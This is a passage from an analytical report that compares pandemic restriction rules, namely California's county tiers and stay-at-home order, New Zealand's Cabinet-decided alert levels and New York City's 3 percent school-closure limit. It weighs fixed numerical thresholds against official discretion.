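A county could also request adjudication. It had to give notice by Monday evening and send its evidence by Wednesday. It stayed in its current tier while the state considered the request, but it could delay a move by no more than one weekly cycle. The state published both the request and the decision. CapRadio, a public radio station in Sacramento, reported that ten counties contested their tiers over about two months in the autumn of 2020 and that the state approved four requests.

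The state generally corrected bad data but refused to make exceptions for counties with sound data. San Mateo County won one of its three requests by showing that a testing site had made an error. In May 2021 the state approved a request from small Mariposa County, which had recorded three cases in a week and found that one belonged to an earlier week. Removing that case cut the rate from 2.4 to 1.6 and moved the week's result from orange to yellow, according to the California Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 County Tier Adjudication* (2021).

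San Diego County appealed its tier in November 2020 without disputing the numbers. It argued that closing restaurants would miss the problem, because only 7.4 percent of October's cases had a link to restaurants or bars. The California Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 County Tier Adjudication Request* (2020) shows that the state rejected the appeal because transmission was high and the figures fitted the tier. Shasta County blamed a school outbreak and also lost. Placer County lost with much the same argument as San Diego, and one of its supervisors then announced that county leaders would not enforce the new restrictions. The state's strictness kept counties from using adjudication to avoid restrictions each week, but the state still depended on local officials to carry out its decisions.

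Small counties had separate rules because a few infections could change their case rates sharply. In a yellow county with few residents, one case a week for two weeks could trigger a stricter tier. The state therefore also looked at the absolute number of cases before tightening restrictions in counties with fewer than 106,000 people. From April 2021 it used the same kind of count to let these counties loosen restrictions, provided their vaccination rate was not far below the state average.

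### The emergency brake

On 16 November 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom announced an "emergency brake" that tightened restrictions without waiting for the formula. Cases were rising faster than at any earlier point in the pandemic. The next day, 28 counties moved into the purple tier, which then covered 94.1 percent of the population, according to his office's *Governor Newsom Announces New Immediate Actions to Curb COVID-19 Transmission* (2020). Nine other counties moved back to red and two to orange.

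The state also suspended much of the procedure that had slowed tier changes. It could now reassign a county on any day, move it back several tiers at once and use the newest reliable data. Counties had one day to close businesses. A county could also no longer stay in its tier while it appealed, according to *California Takes Action to Curb COVID19 Transmission*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

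Cal OES's launch announcement, *Governor Newsom Unveils Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020), had already reserved a power to intervene sooner over "concerning factors like hospitalizations", without giving a number. Newsom's use of the brake was therefore consistent with the original plan, but the new deadlines and appeal rules were revisions. The case-rate limit remained 7. The November surge was a good reason for the state to use its freedom to act faster than the formula when conditions worsened, since the formula still relied on figures more than a week old.

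Three days later the state banned most gatherings and non-essential business between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. in purple counties. In *From Emergency Brake to Stop Signs; New State Orders Halt Late-Night Gatherings* (2020), the California State Association of Counties took credit for softening the order. Its members had argued for fewer restricted hours, more time to prepare and an exemption for counties outside the purple tier.

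### The stay-at-home order

Daily cases had still more than doubled since mid-November, from 8,743 to 18,588, so in early December the state added a second system on top of the tiers. The California Department of Public Health's *Regional Stay at Home Order* divided the state into five regions. If a region had less than 15 percent of its adult intensive-care capacity available, residents had to stay at home except for essential activities, restaurants could not serve people on the premises, and shops could admit only 20 percent of their usual capacity. The trigger was close to automatic, because the restrictions began 24 hours after the state found that capacity had fallen below the threshold.

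At first the trigger worked as written. The Sacramento region's available ICU capacity fell to 14.3 percent on 9 December and the restrictions began the following night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stay-at-home order issued for Sacramento region after ICU shortage hits critical level* (2020). By the next Monday, capacity had risen to 15.1 percent, but the local station ABC10 reported that the restrictions would stay because the order had a three-week minimum. Four of the five regions, with about 98 percent of the state's population, eventually came under the order.

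The state adjusted the percentage of free intensive care beds to keep room for people with other illnesses. If COVID patients made up more than 30 percent of those in intensive care, it deducted half a percentage point for every point above 30. A region with 20 percent of its beds free and COVID patients in half of the occupied ones therefore counted as having 10 percent free. A region could have a reported capacity of zero and still have empty beds.

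To leave the order, a region needed a projected capacity of at least 15 percent four weeks later. To make the projection, the state assumed that current cases would grow or shrink at the current rate of transmission, that 9 percent of new cases would need hospital care, and that 12 percent of those patients would need intensive care for 12 days. A thousand new cases would thus send about 11 people to intensive care. Using a projection had the advantage that a region could reopen once its hospitals were on course to recover. But the state kept the projections secret, although residents could look up current capacity every day.

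On 12 January the state lifted the order in the Sacramento region, where official capacity was 9.4 percent. Restaurant owners scrambled to rehire staff and order food. George Rutherford, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, asked in the Associated Press' *It’s a secret* (2021), "What happened to the 15%?" A state spokeswoman replied that hospital conditions "cannot be boiled down to a single data point" and that publishing one would mislead people, although the state had used a single percentage to close businesses across most of California.

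The California Department of Public Health later published the projections in *ICU Data*. The table gives the Sacramento region's results around the date the region reopened.

| Date of projection | Beds free at the start | Daily cases per 100,000 | Projected beds free in four weeks | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 19.7% | 44.0 | 25.9% | Kept the order |
| 7 January | 13.6% | 51.4 | 13.8% | Kept the order |
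| 11 January | 19.9% | 53.2 | 19.2% | Lifted the order the next day |
| 14 January | 16.9% | 54.8 | 13.3% | Did not reimpose it |

The projection of 4 January already met the condition for lifting the order, and the three-week minimum had passed. The state kept the order because few people had taken tests over the holidays, and it suspected that the recorded case rate was too low. Recorded cases did rise again, so the override was sensible, but nobody outside the government could see that it had happened.

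The improvement between 7 and 11 January is harder to interpret, because the case rate went up slightly. The number of free beds changed, but by 11 January the state had begun using hospitals' revised counts of their staffed beds. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better counting. The published formula for the projections also leaves out the deduction for COVID patients, which helps explain why the projection started from 19.9 percent when the official capacity was less than half that.

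The two measures left a gap in the rules. Sacramento's current capacity was below 15 percent and its projected capacity was above it, so the region met the conditions for both entering and leaving the order. Twelve days after the region left, the state was still finalizing its rules for re-entry.

Southern California's projection reached 22.2 percent on 21 January, which should also have ended its restrictions. Three days later, the state announced that the region's projection was still below 15 percent (California Department of Public Health, *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts*, 2021). It later explained that cases had dropped suddenly and it had wanted a few more days to make sure the fall was real. That was a good reason to wait, but the announcement misreported the latest projection.

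On 25 January the state ended the order everywhere. Officially, Southern California and the San Joaquin Valley still had no intensive-care capacity, but the state projected that they would have 33.3 and 22.3 percent, respectively, in four weeks. The California Department of Public Health's *Public Health Officials Lift Regional Stay at Home Order for All Regions* (2021) also cited slower transmission and the 4,100 medical workers the state had sent to help hospitals and other facilities. Officials released every region's projections several hours later without explaining how the inputs produced the results, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California reveals data used to lift stay-at-home order*. Kevin Faulconer, a former mayor of San Diego who was considering a run against Newsom, accused him of deciding people's fate "on a whim".

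The later figures mostly support the decisions. Sacramento had 19.5 percent of its beds free on 8 February, almost exactly as projected on 11 January. On 22 February Southern California had 19.5 percent free and the San Joaquin Valley 16.8 percent, both above the threshold, although the Southern California projection had been nearly 14 points too high. Publishing the projections from the start would have shown people that officials had twice delayed reopening out of caution, and that the re-entry rules had a gap. For the tiers, by contrast, the California Department of Public Health posted each county's case rate, adjusted rate, positivity and testing rate every week, so residents could check the state's calculations.

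### Raising the limits after vaccination

On 4 March 2021 California in effect set a trigger for revising its own thresholds. It announced that it would loosen the tiers once it had given enough vaccine to the areas that COVID had hit hardest, the quarter of the state with the poorest living conditions. After 2 million doses there, purple would start above 10 daily cases per 100,000 instead of 7. After 4 million, red would start at 6 instead of 4 and orange at 2 instead of 1.

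The state reached 2 million doses on 12 March. Thirteen counties, including Los Angeles and Orange, moved from purple to red two days later, according to the California Department of Public Health (2021). The state applied the new limits to past weeks, so these counties did not have to wait two more weeks. The second set of limits took effect on 7 April.

The medical case for a revision was strong. The state had given vaccination priority to residents over 65, who were at high risk, so the same number of infections would put fewer people in hospital. Governor Gavin Newsom's office gave this reasoning in *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* and also claimed that vaccines would slow the spread of the virus.

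But the office did not show how it chose the new limits. Raising the limit from 7 to 10 allows about 43 percent more cases, so the average case would have to become 30 percent less likely to cause serious illness to keep total harm at the limit the same. For the yellow tier, where the limit rose from 1 to 2, the risk per case would have to halve. Those reductions may well have happened, but the state could have published an estimate for others to check.

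The trigger was also a weak test of whether the risk had fallen. When the state announced the plan, it had already delivered 1.6 million of the first 2 million doses and expected to deliver the rest within two weeks. The targeted areas held a quarter of the state's 40 million people, so after 2 million doses at most one in five of them had received any vaccine. The count was statewide, so a county that had vaccinated few of its own residents got the higher limit too. Officials also controlled the vaccine supply and had just reserved 40 percent of it for these areas. But they could reach the target only by vaccinating people who badly needed protection, so trying to meet it was useful in itself.

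Political pressure influenced some of the spring changes. The counties' association, CSAC, said in *Blueprint Adjustments Explained* (2021) that its "persistent advocacy" had "compelled" the state to make three adjustments, including the rule that let small counties use absolute case numbers to loosen restrictions. The association did not claim credit for the vaccine triggers, so its statement is not evidence that lobbying produced the higher limits.

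Infections did not surge after the change either. By 11 May no county was purple, according to the California Department of Public Health's *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts*, and California had the lowest case rate in the country early that month. The higher limits made it easier for counties to avoid purple, but they cannot explain the low case rate. This is only modest support for the revision, because the winter wave was already receding when it took effect and vaccination continued afterwards.

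The revisions followed a real fall in risk, although the state never showed that they were the right size. Announcing them in advance had some value because residents knew what would change and why, and because the second target committed the state not to loosen the tiers again until it had more than doubled the number of doses delivered. But the published rules contained no matching trigger for lowering the limits if, for example, a new variant made the vaccines less effective.

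### A date replaces the tiers

In April the state announced that it would drop the tiers on 15 June. The California Department of Public Health's *Beyond the Blueprint for a Safer Economy* lists two conditions for this. Anyone aged 16 or over who wanted a vaccine had to be able to get an appointment within two weeks, and hospitalizations had to be "stable and low", especially among vaccinated people. The state gave no number for the second condition, and it kept the option of revisiting the date.

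Businesses could now plan for a particular day instead of waiting for each Tuesday's announcement. But the change also reversed the default. Under the tiers, a county kept its restrictions until its numbers were good enough, whereas now restrictions would end on 15 June unless officials decided that hospitalizations were too high. That decision would be unpopular, and officials would have no threshold to cite in its defense. Five weeks before the date, 49 of the 58 counties were still in red or orange. On 15 June, the state declared both conditions met and reopened every county.

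## New Zealand: alert levels decided by Cabinet rather than by numbers

New Zealand used four alert levels from late March 2020 to 2 December 2021. Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers, chose the level, and the prime minister announced it. No case count or test result changed the level automatically, so people had to wait for the announcement. This differed from California, where residents could work out from their county's case rate which businesses would open the following week. The New Zealand government has since released many of the Cabinet papers, so anyone can compare the written description of each level with the advice ministers received and the level they chose.

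### Four levels and eight factors

The table shows how Cabinet described the state of the epidemic at each level, first in May 2020 and then in stricter wording that August. The May wording comes from the Office of the Prime Minister's *COVID-19* (2020) and the August wording from its *Implementing a rapid response to COVID-19 cases in the community* (2020). In the May paper, "community transmission" means infections that did not come from overseas travel or from a known case or cluster.

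| Level | Description, May 2020 | Description, August 2020 | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Potentially significant undetected community transmission | Sustained and intensive community transmission; widespread outbreaks | Only essential businesses open |
| 3 | Undetected community transmission possible but unlikely | Multiple cases of community transmission; active clusters in several regions | People mostly at home; no face-to-face service in shops |
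| 2 | Spread only within households or known clusters | Limited community transmission; active clusters in more than one region | Gatherings of up to 100; distancing |
| 1 | Isolated cases only | Imported cases; perhaps isolated local transmission | Almost none except at the border |

Before changing the level, Cabinet asked whether the Director-General of Health, the country's most senior health official, was satisfied on four matters:

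- the trend in infections and the reliability of the data
- the capacity for testing and contact tracing
- the measures at the border and in quarantine
- the capacity of the health system

Ministers then weighed four wider factors: the effects of the restrictions on the economy and society, the effects on people at particular risk (such as Māori, Pacific peoples and the over-70s), whether the public supported and obeyed the rules, and whether the government could put the new level into practice. The descriptions in the table related to only the first of these eight factors. None of the eight had a stated weight, and Cabinet always had the final say, whereas a German law of 2021 made restrictions automatic.

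Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern discussed numerical thresholds in the May paper and advised against them. She acknowledged that the thresholds some other governments had set were appealingly clear, but she thought they gave "too much power to just one input" and didn't account for the time it can take to trace a case to its source.

Suppose five people test positive. If they all live with someone who is already in isolation, the outbreak is probably under control. If tracers can find no link between them, many more people probably have the virus. The case count is the same in both situations, and it may take days to learn which one the country is in.

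Ardern's first objection applies mainly to rules with a single indicator, and a government can meet it by combining several, as California did. Her second is harder to answer, because a rule that counts only untraced cases has to wait for the tracing. Cabinet kept the written descriptions, and Ardern called the framework "guidance but not a straitjacket". She also gave ministers a rough guide, without figures, to what they might see at each level, such as fast growth in cases at Level 4.

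By August she thought that earlier edits to the descriptions had made it too easy to move up a level, and that the country was better prepared for new cases. She proposed the stricter wording and repeated that the descriptions were "not firm triggers". The Treasury suggested testing possible thresholds for local restrictions, so that people could plan and businesses could prepare to close. Cabinet adopted the new wording on 10 August, which still included no numbers. The next day officials confirmed a case in Auckland, the country's largest city.

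### An early move to Level 1

The first outbreak had ended sooner than officials expected. The Director-General had advised Cabinet not to consider Level 1 before 26 June 2020, which would have allowed 28 days at the full Level 2 settings, but Cabinet moved the country to Level 1 on 8 June.

The Office of the Prime Minister's *Review of COVID-19 Alert Level 2* (2020) gives the reasons. New cases had stopped, and tests of people without symptoms had found no infections. Two academic groups, working separately with different methods, estimated a probability of around 95 percent or higher that nobody in the country was still infectious. The Director-General revised his advice to say that the country was on track for Level 1 that week.

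One of the groups, led by Nick Wilson, calculated that 28 days without a new locally acquired case would mean a 95 percent probability of elimination, and 42 days about 99 percent. Ardern's paper counted 39 days from 30 April, when the last case with no known source appeared. Counting from the last new case, on 15 May, would have given 24 days. The other group, led by Shaun Hendy, counted from 15 May and also considered elimination highly likely, so the conclusion did not depend on the starting date.

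The Treasury roughly estimated that each extra week at Level 2 would cost NZ$450 million in lost output. At that rate, waiting until 26 June would have cost about NZ$1.2 billion. Ardern also worried that people would be slower to obey the next restrictions if these outlasted the virus. In one survey, the share of people highly concerned about COVID-19 had fallen from 53 percent in late March to 23 percent.

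A fixed 28-day wait would have prolonged restrictions that new evidence had made hard to justify. The virus did not reappear in the community for nine weeks, so the decision looks right in hindsight. But Cabinet had not said beforehand how sure it needed to be. If the estimates had been 85 percent, nobody outside the government could have said whether the country should stay at Level 2.

### The Auckland outbreak and "level 2.5"

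On 12 August 2020, Auckland moved to Level 3 and the rest of the country to Level 2. By 14 August, officials knew of 30 cases, 29 of them in one cluster. In *COVID-19 Resurgence* (Office of the Prime Minister, 2020), written for that day's Cabinet meeting, Ardern judged that the outbreak fitted Level 3 in Auckland and Level 1 elsewhere.

Even Auckland only loosely fitted the new description of Level 3, which included clusters in several regions. Auckland had one cluster, and tracers had connected nearly all the cases to one another, so few of them counted as community transmission in the sense Ardern had used in May. The Director-General did not yet know how the virus had entered the country and was waiting for test results from other regions. He preferred to keep both levels for another 12 days, and Cabinet agreed.

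By the next review, on 24 August, Auckland's situation best fitted the description of Level 2. The Office of the Prime Minister's *COVID-19 Resurgence* paper for that meeting gives the Director-General's interim view that the whole country could be at Level 2 from 26 August. Because of that view, Ardern left out the option of keeping Auckland at Level 3 and everywhere else at Level 2, but Cabinet chose that option until 30 August.

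Ardern told the public that the Director-General had advised keeping the restrictions a little longer, according to Newshub's *COVID-19 alert level decision* (2020). The released paper contains only his earlier view. He may well have changed his mind, since he gave his final advice separately on the day of the meeting, and officials were still tracing several hundred possible contacts from five churches.

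By the morning of 31 August, Auckland had moved to Level 2 with extra restrictions, which Ardern called "level 2.5" (Newshub, *Coronavirus*, 2020). Social gatherings were limited to 10 people instead of the usual 100, with up to 50 allowed at approved funerals.

For the 4 September review, the Director-General's interim recommendation was to raise the limit to 50, but Cabinet kept it at 10. Ten days later, Cabinet agreed in principle to move the rest of the country to Level 1 on 21 September, although his interim advice was to keep it at Level 2 until 28 September, according to the Office of the Minister of Health's *COVID-19 Resurgence* (2020).

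He then supported the earlier date but proposed a temporary limit of 500 people at indoor gatherings, which he called Level "1 plus". The health minister's paper for 21 September, *COVID-19 Resurgence* (Office of the Minister of Health, 2020), advised against this because the minister wanted to keep Level 1 as close as possible to normal life. An official who had worked on New Zealand's system told Rohan and colleagues that the government sometimes did more than its advisers proposed and sometimes less, and both happened in these weeks.

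The half level gave Cabinet an extra choice but made the scale harder to follow. Another New Zealand official later thought the government should perhaps have accepted that "you're either a three or a two".

Still, September 2020 provides one of the better arguments against fixed case thresholds. The table gives the numbers at the time of Cabinet's main decisions, taken from the Office of the Prime Minister's *COVID-19 Resurgence* (2020) paper for 4 September.

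| Date in 2020 | Decision | Open clusters | Cases in previous 14 days | Active cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Move to Level 3 | 15 | 115 | 219 |
| 13 May | Move to Level 2 | 9 | 22 | 74 |
| 8 June | Move to Level 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 September | Under review at Level 2 | 1 | 70 | 94 |

New Zealand had 70 recent cases in September, more than three times as many as when it first moved to Level 2 in May. If Cabinet had used its experience in May to set a rule, such as requiring fewer than 30 cases in a fortnight for Level 2, Auckland would have gone back to Level 3. But nearly all 70 cases were in one cluster, and the nine people who had tested positive since Auckland moved to Level 2 were contacts whom tracers had already isolated.

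Some later cases were more worrying, because infected people had visited others against health advice and had not told tracers about all their contacts. Even so, the fortnightly count had fallen to 25 by 18 September. Auckland avoided a return to Level 3, which the Treasury estimated had cost the country about $200 million a week more than Level 2.

### A lockdown after one case

On 17 August 2021, officials told Cabinet that one person in Auckland had the virus and that they did not know the source. Cabinet's minutes, *COVID-19* (2021), record that ministers agreed in principle to put Auckland into Level 4 and left four of them to decide the timing and details. The whole country went into lockdown, at first until 20 August for most regions and until 24 August for Auckland and nearby Coromandel. The Office of the Minister for COVID-19 Response (2021) then proposed keeping everyone at Level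 4 for longer.

Under the August 2020 descriptions of the alert levels, Level 4 was for widespread outbreaks, and a single case fitted Level 1 better. In its plan from that month for responding to new cases, Cabinet also assumed that a region would first go to Level 3 for about four days, because moving straight to Level 4 was impractical.

But the same plan explained why one case could justify a severe response. In draft modelling, if a border worker infected someone and that second person was the first to test positive, about 15 other people probably already had the virus. Ardern had argued then that a short lockdown was a kind of insurance, because the country would lose a few days of business if the outbreak was small but avoid a longer lockdown later if it was large. The argument was stronger in 2021 because that outbreak involved the more infectious Delta variant.

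Cases kept rising after the lockdown began. On 30 August, ministers considered keeping Auckland at Level 4 for at least two more weeks while moving the regions south of it to Level 3, according to the New Zealand Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response* (2021).

California's case-rate limits would have triggered a response much too late for a country trying to eliminate the virus. Even the original limit for its loosest tier, just under one new case a day per 100,000 people, would have allowed about 16 cases a day in Auckland, a city of around 1.7 million. However, New Zealand could have promised in advance to lock down after a single case with no known source. That rule would also have been numerical, and everyone would have known when it applied. The lockdown is therefore a stronger argument against waiting for high case rates than against committing in advance.

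### The 90 percent condition

In October 2021, the government did set a clear numerical condition. It planned to replace the alert levels with a "traffic light" system of red, orange and green, which would let vaccinated people do more. According to the Science Media Centre, Auckland would leave lockdown and enter at red when each of its three district health boards, which ran public health care in their areas, had fully vaccinated 90 percent of eligible people. The rest of the country would enter at orange once the other 17 boards had reached 90 percent, though the South Island might enter earlier if its own boards had done so.

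By 17 November the plan had changed. RNZ's *Covid-19* (2021) reported that the whole country would probably switch soon after 29 November, with less vaccinated regions starting at red. On 22 November Ardern set the switch for 11:59 p.m. on 2 December. The national vaccination rate was 83 percent, according to the Ministry of Health's transcript of the announcement.

Four boards had reached 90 percent when the system began: Auckland, Waitematā, Capital and Coast, and Canterbury, according to the health ministry's update of 3 December, reprinted in the Times' *92 cases* (2021). Waitematā and Canterbury had only just reached it. Neither of October's conditions had been met, since only two of Auckland's three boards and two of the other 17 were at the target.

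The Ministry of Health announced that the average vaccination rate across Auckland's three district health boards had reached 90 percent, and later predicted that all three would be at 90 percent by 15 December. Other areas were much further from that level. Stuff's *Vaccination rates by district health board* (2021) listed the West Coast of the South Island at 77 percent on 24 November. Ministry figures published on the day the system began showed a national rate of 86 percent and a rate of 69 percent for Māori.

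Ardern defended the fixed date, saying it provided certainty and gave "people, communities and businesses time to prepare", in a government statement carried by Scoop's *NZ Moves Forward Into Traffic Lights On Dec 3*. She also said Delta "is here and it is not going away", according to RNZ's *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern provides post-Cabinet update* (2021). She argued that high vaccination rates and vaccine passes, which people needed to enter places such as bars and gyms, left New Zealand better prepared than most countries.

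These are reasonable arguments for moving away from the alert levels. Auckland had been under restrictions for more than three months, and restaurant owners could not know when to rehire staff while their region waited for its slowest board. But the persistence of Delta does little to explain why the condition had changed, because the variant had already been spreading for two months when the government set that condition. In October, the government could also have foreseen the wish for a firm date.

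The government openly revised the rule, replacing the vaccination threshold with a single date for everyone and giving 11 days' notice of the exact time. Vaccination was no longer the condition for the move, but ministers still considered it among other factors, and Ardern said it would affect each region's colour. Northland and several other North Island districts started at red alongside Auckland, and no region started at green. But the whole South Island, including the West Coast, started at orange, according to Re: News.

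The original condition protected less vaccinated areas, because a high national average could not make up for a low rate on the West Coast. It protected Māori less directly. It set no separate threshold for them, so a board could reach 90 percent overall while a much smaller share of its Māori residents had received two doses. Dropping the condition removed the protection for less vaccinated areas.

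### Why many officials preferred judgement

The study by Rohan and colleagues is the best available account of how officials in different countries saw the choice between thresholds and judgement. The researchers interviewed the 18 officials between December 2023 and March 2024, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, and grouped their answers by theme. Many valued the flexibility of setting levels by judgement but still wanted data to guide the decision.

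One official recalled that "everyone wanted thresholds" because a threshold is definite and a government can point to it. But the virus and the evidence kept changing, and the official saw no solid basis for choosing a number or keeping it up to date. Others feared that an automatic method would weaken politicians' sense of responsibility for the decision, or would leave out people whose cooperation the government needed. Restrictions also caused social and economic harm that was hard to put into a formula. South Africa tried to take account of the economy, but it had much less data on economic harm than on infections.

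Some officials also thought that discretion worked better when scientists advised and politicians decided. The scientists could then keep to the evidence while the politicians were accountable for the trade-offs. Consulting ministers and outside groups took time, but one official said that by the end "everyone actually believes in it".

The researchers recommend avoiding fixed thresholds for a new pathogen, because data and knowledge can change quickly. If a government uses them anyway, the researchers advise adding a manual adjudication process like California's. They also advise settling the decision-making process before an emergency and reviewing the indicators as vaccines and treatments appear.

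Singapore's two years at orange show why a review matters, but they are not clear evidence for or against setting criteria in advance. Officials had designed the system before COVID-19 to coordinate government agencies, and they kept its cautious criteria when they began using it to inform the public, so the long spell at orange is a fair reason to criticise criteria set in advance. But a fixed rule could also have overcome the officials' reluctance to go to red.

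The study has important limits. The officials were judging systems they had worked on, so they had reason to think well of the discretion they or their colleagues had used. The researchers found many of them through their own contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, which they acknowledge may have favoured certain views. They interviewed an average of only two or three people per system. They did not interview the restaurant owners and parents who had to plan around the levels, and who might have cared more about knowing the next change in advance.

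Without formal evaluations of the systems, the interviews can explain why officials liked judgement but can't show that it led to fewer deaths or shorter restrictions than thresholds would have. Some of the recommendations draw on earlier research about warning systems as well as the interviews.

### The cost of discretion

The clearest cost of New Zealand's approach was in the regions outside Auckland. According to the Cabinet papers for four reviews in a row, from 14 August to 14 September 2020, these regions best fitted Level 1, but they stayed at Level 2 for 40 days. Officials confirmed only four cases there in that time, all in the town of Tokoroa and linked to the Auckland cluster. The Treasury estimated that Level 2 cost the country about $300 million a week, with a third of the loss in Auckland. On those figures, the restrictions elsewhere cost more than $1.1 billion.

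Ministers had reasons for waiting. From 31 August Aucklanders could travel freely, and the virus would have spread faster in places without restrictions. In early September, modellers estimated a 20 to 30 percent probability of an undetected case in the North Island outside Auckland, and 5 to 10 percent in the South Island. The Treasury thought the risk in the South Island was low enough to suggest moving it to Level 1, which would have saved about $70 million a week. Both positions were defensible. The absence of a wider outbreak doesn't show which was right, because a precaution can be worth taking even if it turns out not to be needed.

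It is much harder to say whether Cabinet kept its commitment. The descriptions pointed to Level 1, but Cabinet had only promised to consider them along with seven other factors, including public opinion and practical difficulty. The factors had no stated weights, so they could have justified almost any level. Ministers could therefore claim to have followed the framework exactly, even on the four occasions when a critic could say Cabinet had ignored it. By contrast, anyone with the vaccination figures could see on 2 December 2021 that the 90 percent condition had not been met.

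The public also had to judge the decisions without seeing the evidence. The released copies of the August 2020 papers are stamped 16 November, about three months after the first of those decisions, and they give only the Director-General's interim advice. Readers of a frontier safety policy have a similar problem when its thresholds are in words. They may have to trust the developer's claim that a model doesn't give a novice "meaningful" help, and they can't count on seeing the internal advice later.

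New Zealand could have reduced this problem without adopting a formula. The papers already recorded which level's description fitted the situation, the Director-General's advice so far, and why Ardern or the health minister favoured something else. If the government had published that record and the final advice with each announcement, people could have judged the reasons while the restrictions were still in force. They would also have seen the same departure from the descriptions in review after review. That pattern would have been a good reason to rewrite the Level 1 description so that it specified what should happen in a region with no cases when a neighbouring region has an outbreak.

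## Thresholds kept, then dropped, in New York City, Ohio and other states

In the summer of 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York City tied the largest school system in the United States to a single percentage, leaving himself much less discretion than New Zealand's Cabinet had kept. Over the following year, the governors of New York, Ohio, Colorado and Oregon also had to decide whether to follow thresholds their states had published in advance, and only Oregon's governor followed them.

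### New York City's 3 percent limit

On 31 July 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that schools would open in September only if fewer than 3 percent of the city's COVID tests were positive. They would close again if the seven-day average reached 3 percent. Positivity had been below that level since 10 June and was 1 percent on the day he spoke, so the limit looked easy to meet. He called it "a statement of rigor, but also a statement of belief" (New York City Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2020).

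The city did not explain the scientific basis for the number. Isaac Weisfuse, an epidemiologist at Cornell University, told NY1 (2020), a local news channel, that he had never really heard an explanation. Other authorities were less strict. The journalist David Zweig pointed out that the CDC put schools in its lowest risk category when local positivity was under 3 percent, and in the second lowest when it was 3 to 5 percent. The CDC did not recommend closing schools at any particular rate. Arizona's limit was 7 percent and Iowa's was 15 percent, according to Good Morning America's *New York City public schools close*.

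Critics suspected that the teachers' union had imposed the 3 percent limit. De Blasio said in July that he constantly discussed the reopening plans with the unions, but in November he said that he and his health advisers had chosen the limit without them. Zweig presented this as a changing story, but the unions could have discussed the plans without choosing the limit. The union's president, Michael Mulgrew, confirmed to NY1 that the figure came from the city.

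The limit was also meant to reassure people. The city had recorded more than 23,000 confirmed and probable COVID deaths that spring, and many teachers and parents were afraid to return. On 13 November, when the average had reached 2.83 percent, de Blasio called the limit "in effect, a social contract" in a radio interview that the New York City Mayor's Office published. He said families and staff had come back because they trusted the city to close the schools if infections rose, and that the city would need their trust again when it reopened them.

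Three days later a reporter asked him why the schools' good safety record did not call for "rational flexibility". He replied that the city had asked people to believe in a standard and had to be consistent, according to another transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office. He had a point, because parents and teachers would have had little reason to believe his next promise if he had dropped the limit the first time it was about to cause disruption.

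### The closure at exactly 3.00 percent

On the morning of 18 November, the seven-day average was exactly 3.00 percent. Officials rechecked the figure and talked to the state, and de Blasio began his daily briefing five hours late. He announced that school buildings would close the next day. About 300,000 of the city's 1.1 million pupils had been attending in person for part of the week.

The state government calculated a rate of only 2.5 percent for the city. City officials counted each test on the day a person took it, while the state counted it on the day the result was reported. Governor Andrew Cuomo's office tried to persuade de Blasio to adopt the state's method, which would have kept the schools open. He declined because he thought the city's method was more accurate. City & State New York's *Avoidable or inevitable* relayed this account from the Wall Street Journal and noted that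 the state's figure might soon pass 3 percent too.

De Blasio was right to refuse. The city had based the limit on its own data, and changing the method on the day of the decision would have meant choosing a method to get a particular answer. Late results also kept changing the city's average for earlier days. A reporter suggested that, on the updated numbers, the city had already reached 3 percent the week before. De Blasio answered that the figure available each morning was the one that counted, according to the New York City Mayor's Office. That rule was somewhat arbitrary, but without a rule, people could have argued about every close reading for weeks.

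But the city had no rule for reopening schools. When a reporter asked why, de Blasio said that closure had at first "seemed far off". So when parents learned on a Wednesday afternoon that schools would close the next day, nobody could tell them for how long.

### Infections inside the schools

The schools chancellor, Richard Carranza, said at the same briefing that positivity in the schools was 0.19 percent. The schools tested a random sample of people without symptoms, so comparing this figure with the city's 3 percent exaggerated how much safer the schools were. Many critics made that comparison and concluded that schools were far safer than the rest of the city.

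*COVID-19 Infections among Students and Staff in New York City Public Schools* (Varma, Thamkittikasem and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by using two statistical models to estimate the share of all New Yorkers who had the virus each week, whether or not they had been tested. Of the 234,132 people tested in schools between 9 October and 18 December, 986 (0.4 percent) were positive. The weekly share in schools was below both models' estimates for the city in four of the eight weeks and between them in the other four.

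The researchers also followed 36,423 people who had been in close contact with an infected person at school. Only 191 of them, or 0.5 percent, tested positive. Where the team could work out who had probably infected whom, about half the infections passed between staff and 8 percent between pupils. Recorded infections were more common among staff than among other adults in the city, but staff also took far more tests.

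All the researchers worked for the city, and Varma was the mayor's senior health adviser. Families who chose in-person lessons may also have been more careful than others. Even so, the results suggest the schools added little to the epidemic, so closing them probably prevented few infections.

Some of this was already known on 18 November. The city had been publishing the low school figures, and de Blasio acknowledged "some debate" among his staff about the limit. He defended it as a sign of a wider problem in the city, where infections were rising quickly. But even a good citywide warning need not lead to closing schools. Restaurants could still serve customers indoors until 10 p.m., and several experts thought they were a more likely source of infection. The state had the final say over restaurants, while de Blasio controlled the schools. His promise covered what he had the power to close,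 though other places may have needed closing more.

### The return of younger pupils

On 29 November, de Blasio dropped the limit. Children from preschool to fifth grade could return on 7 December, and pupils at special education schools three days later. Older pupils had to keep learning at home. The citywide average was then 3.9 percent, well above the level at which he had closed the schools.

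The city replaced the limit with a requirement that every open school test a random fifth of the people attending in person each week, instead of each month. Pupils needed a consent form for testing or a medical exemption to attend. *Mayor de Blasio and Chancellor Carranza Announce Plan* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2020) reported school positivity of 0.28 percent, based on nearly 160,000 tests.

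The next day a CNN presenter asked de Blasio why 3 percent had been dangerous when 3.9 percent was not. He replied that when the city set the limit, "we did not have the information we have now", according to the New York City Mayor's Office. The city did lack that information in July, when it set the limit, but it had most of it by 18 November, when it closed the schools. Almost no new evidence about safety in schools had emerged during the eleven days of closure, and the latest positivity figure was slightly higher than the one Carranza had given on the day the schools closed. The extra testing was new, but the case for changing the limit had been nearly as strong before the closure.

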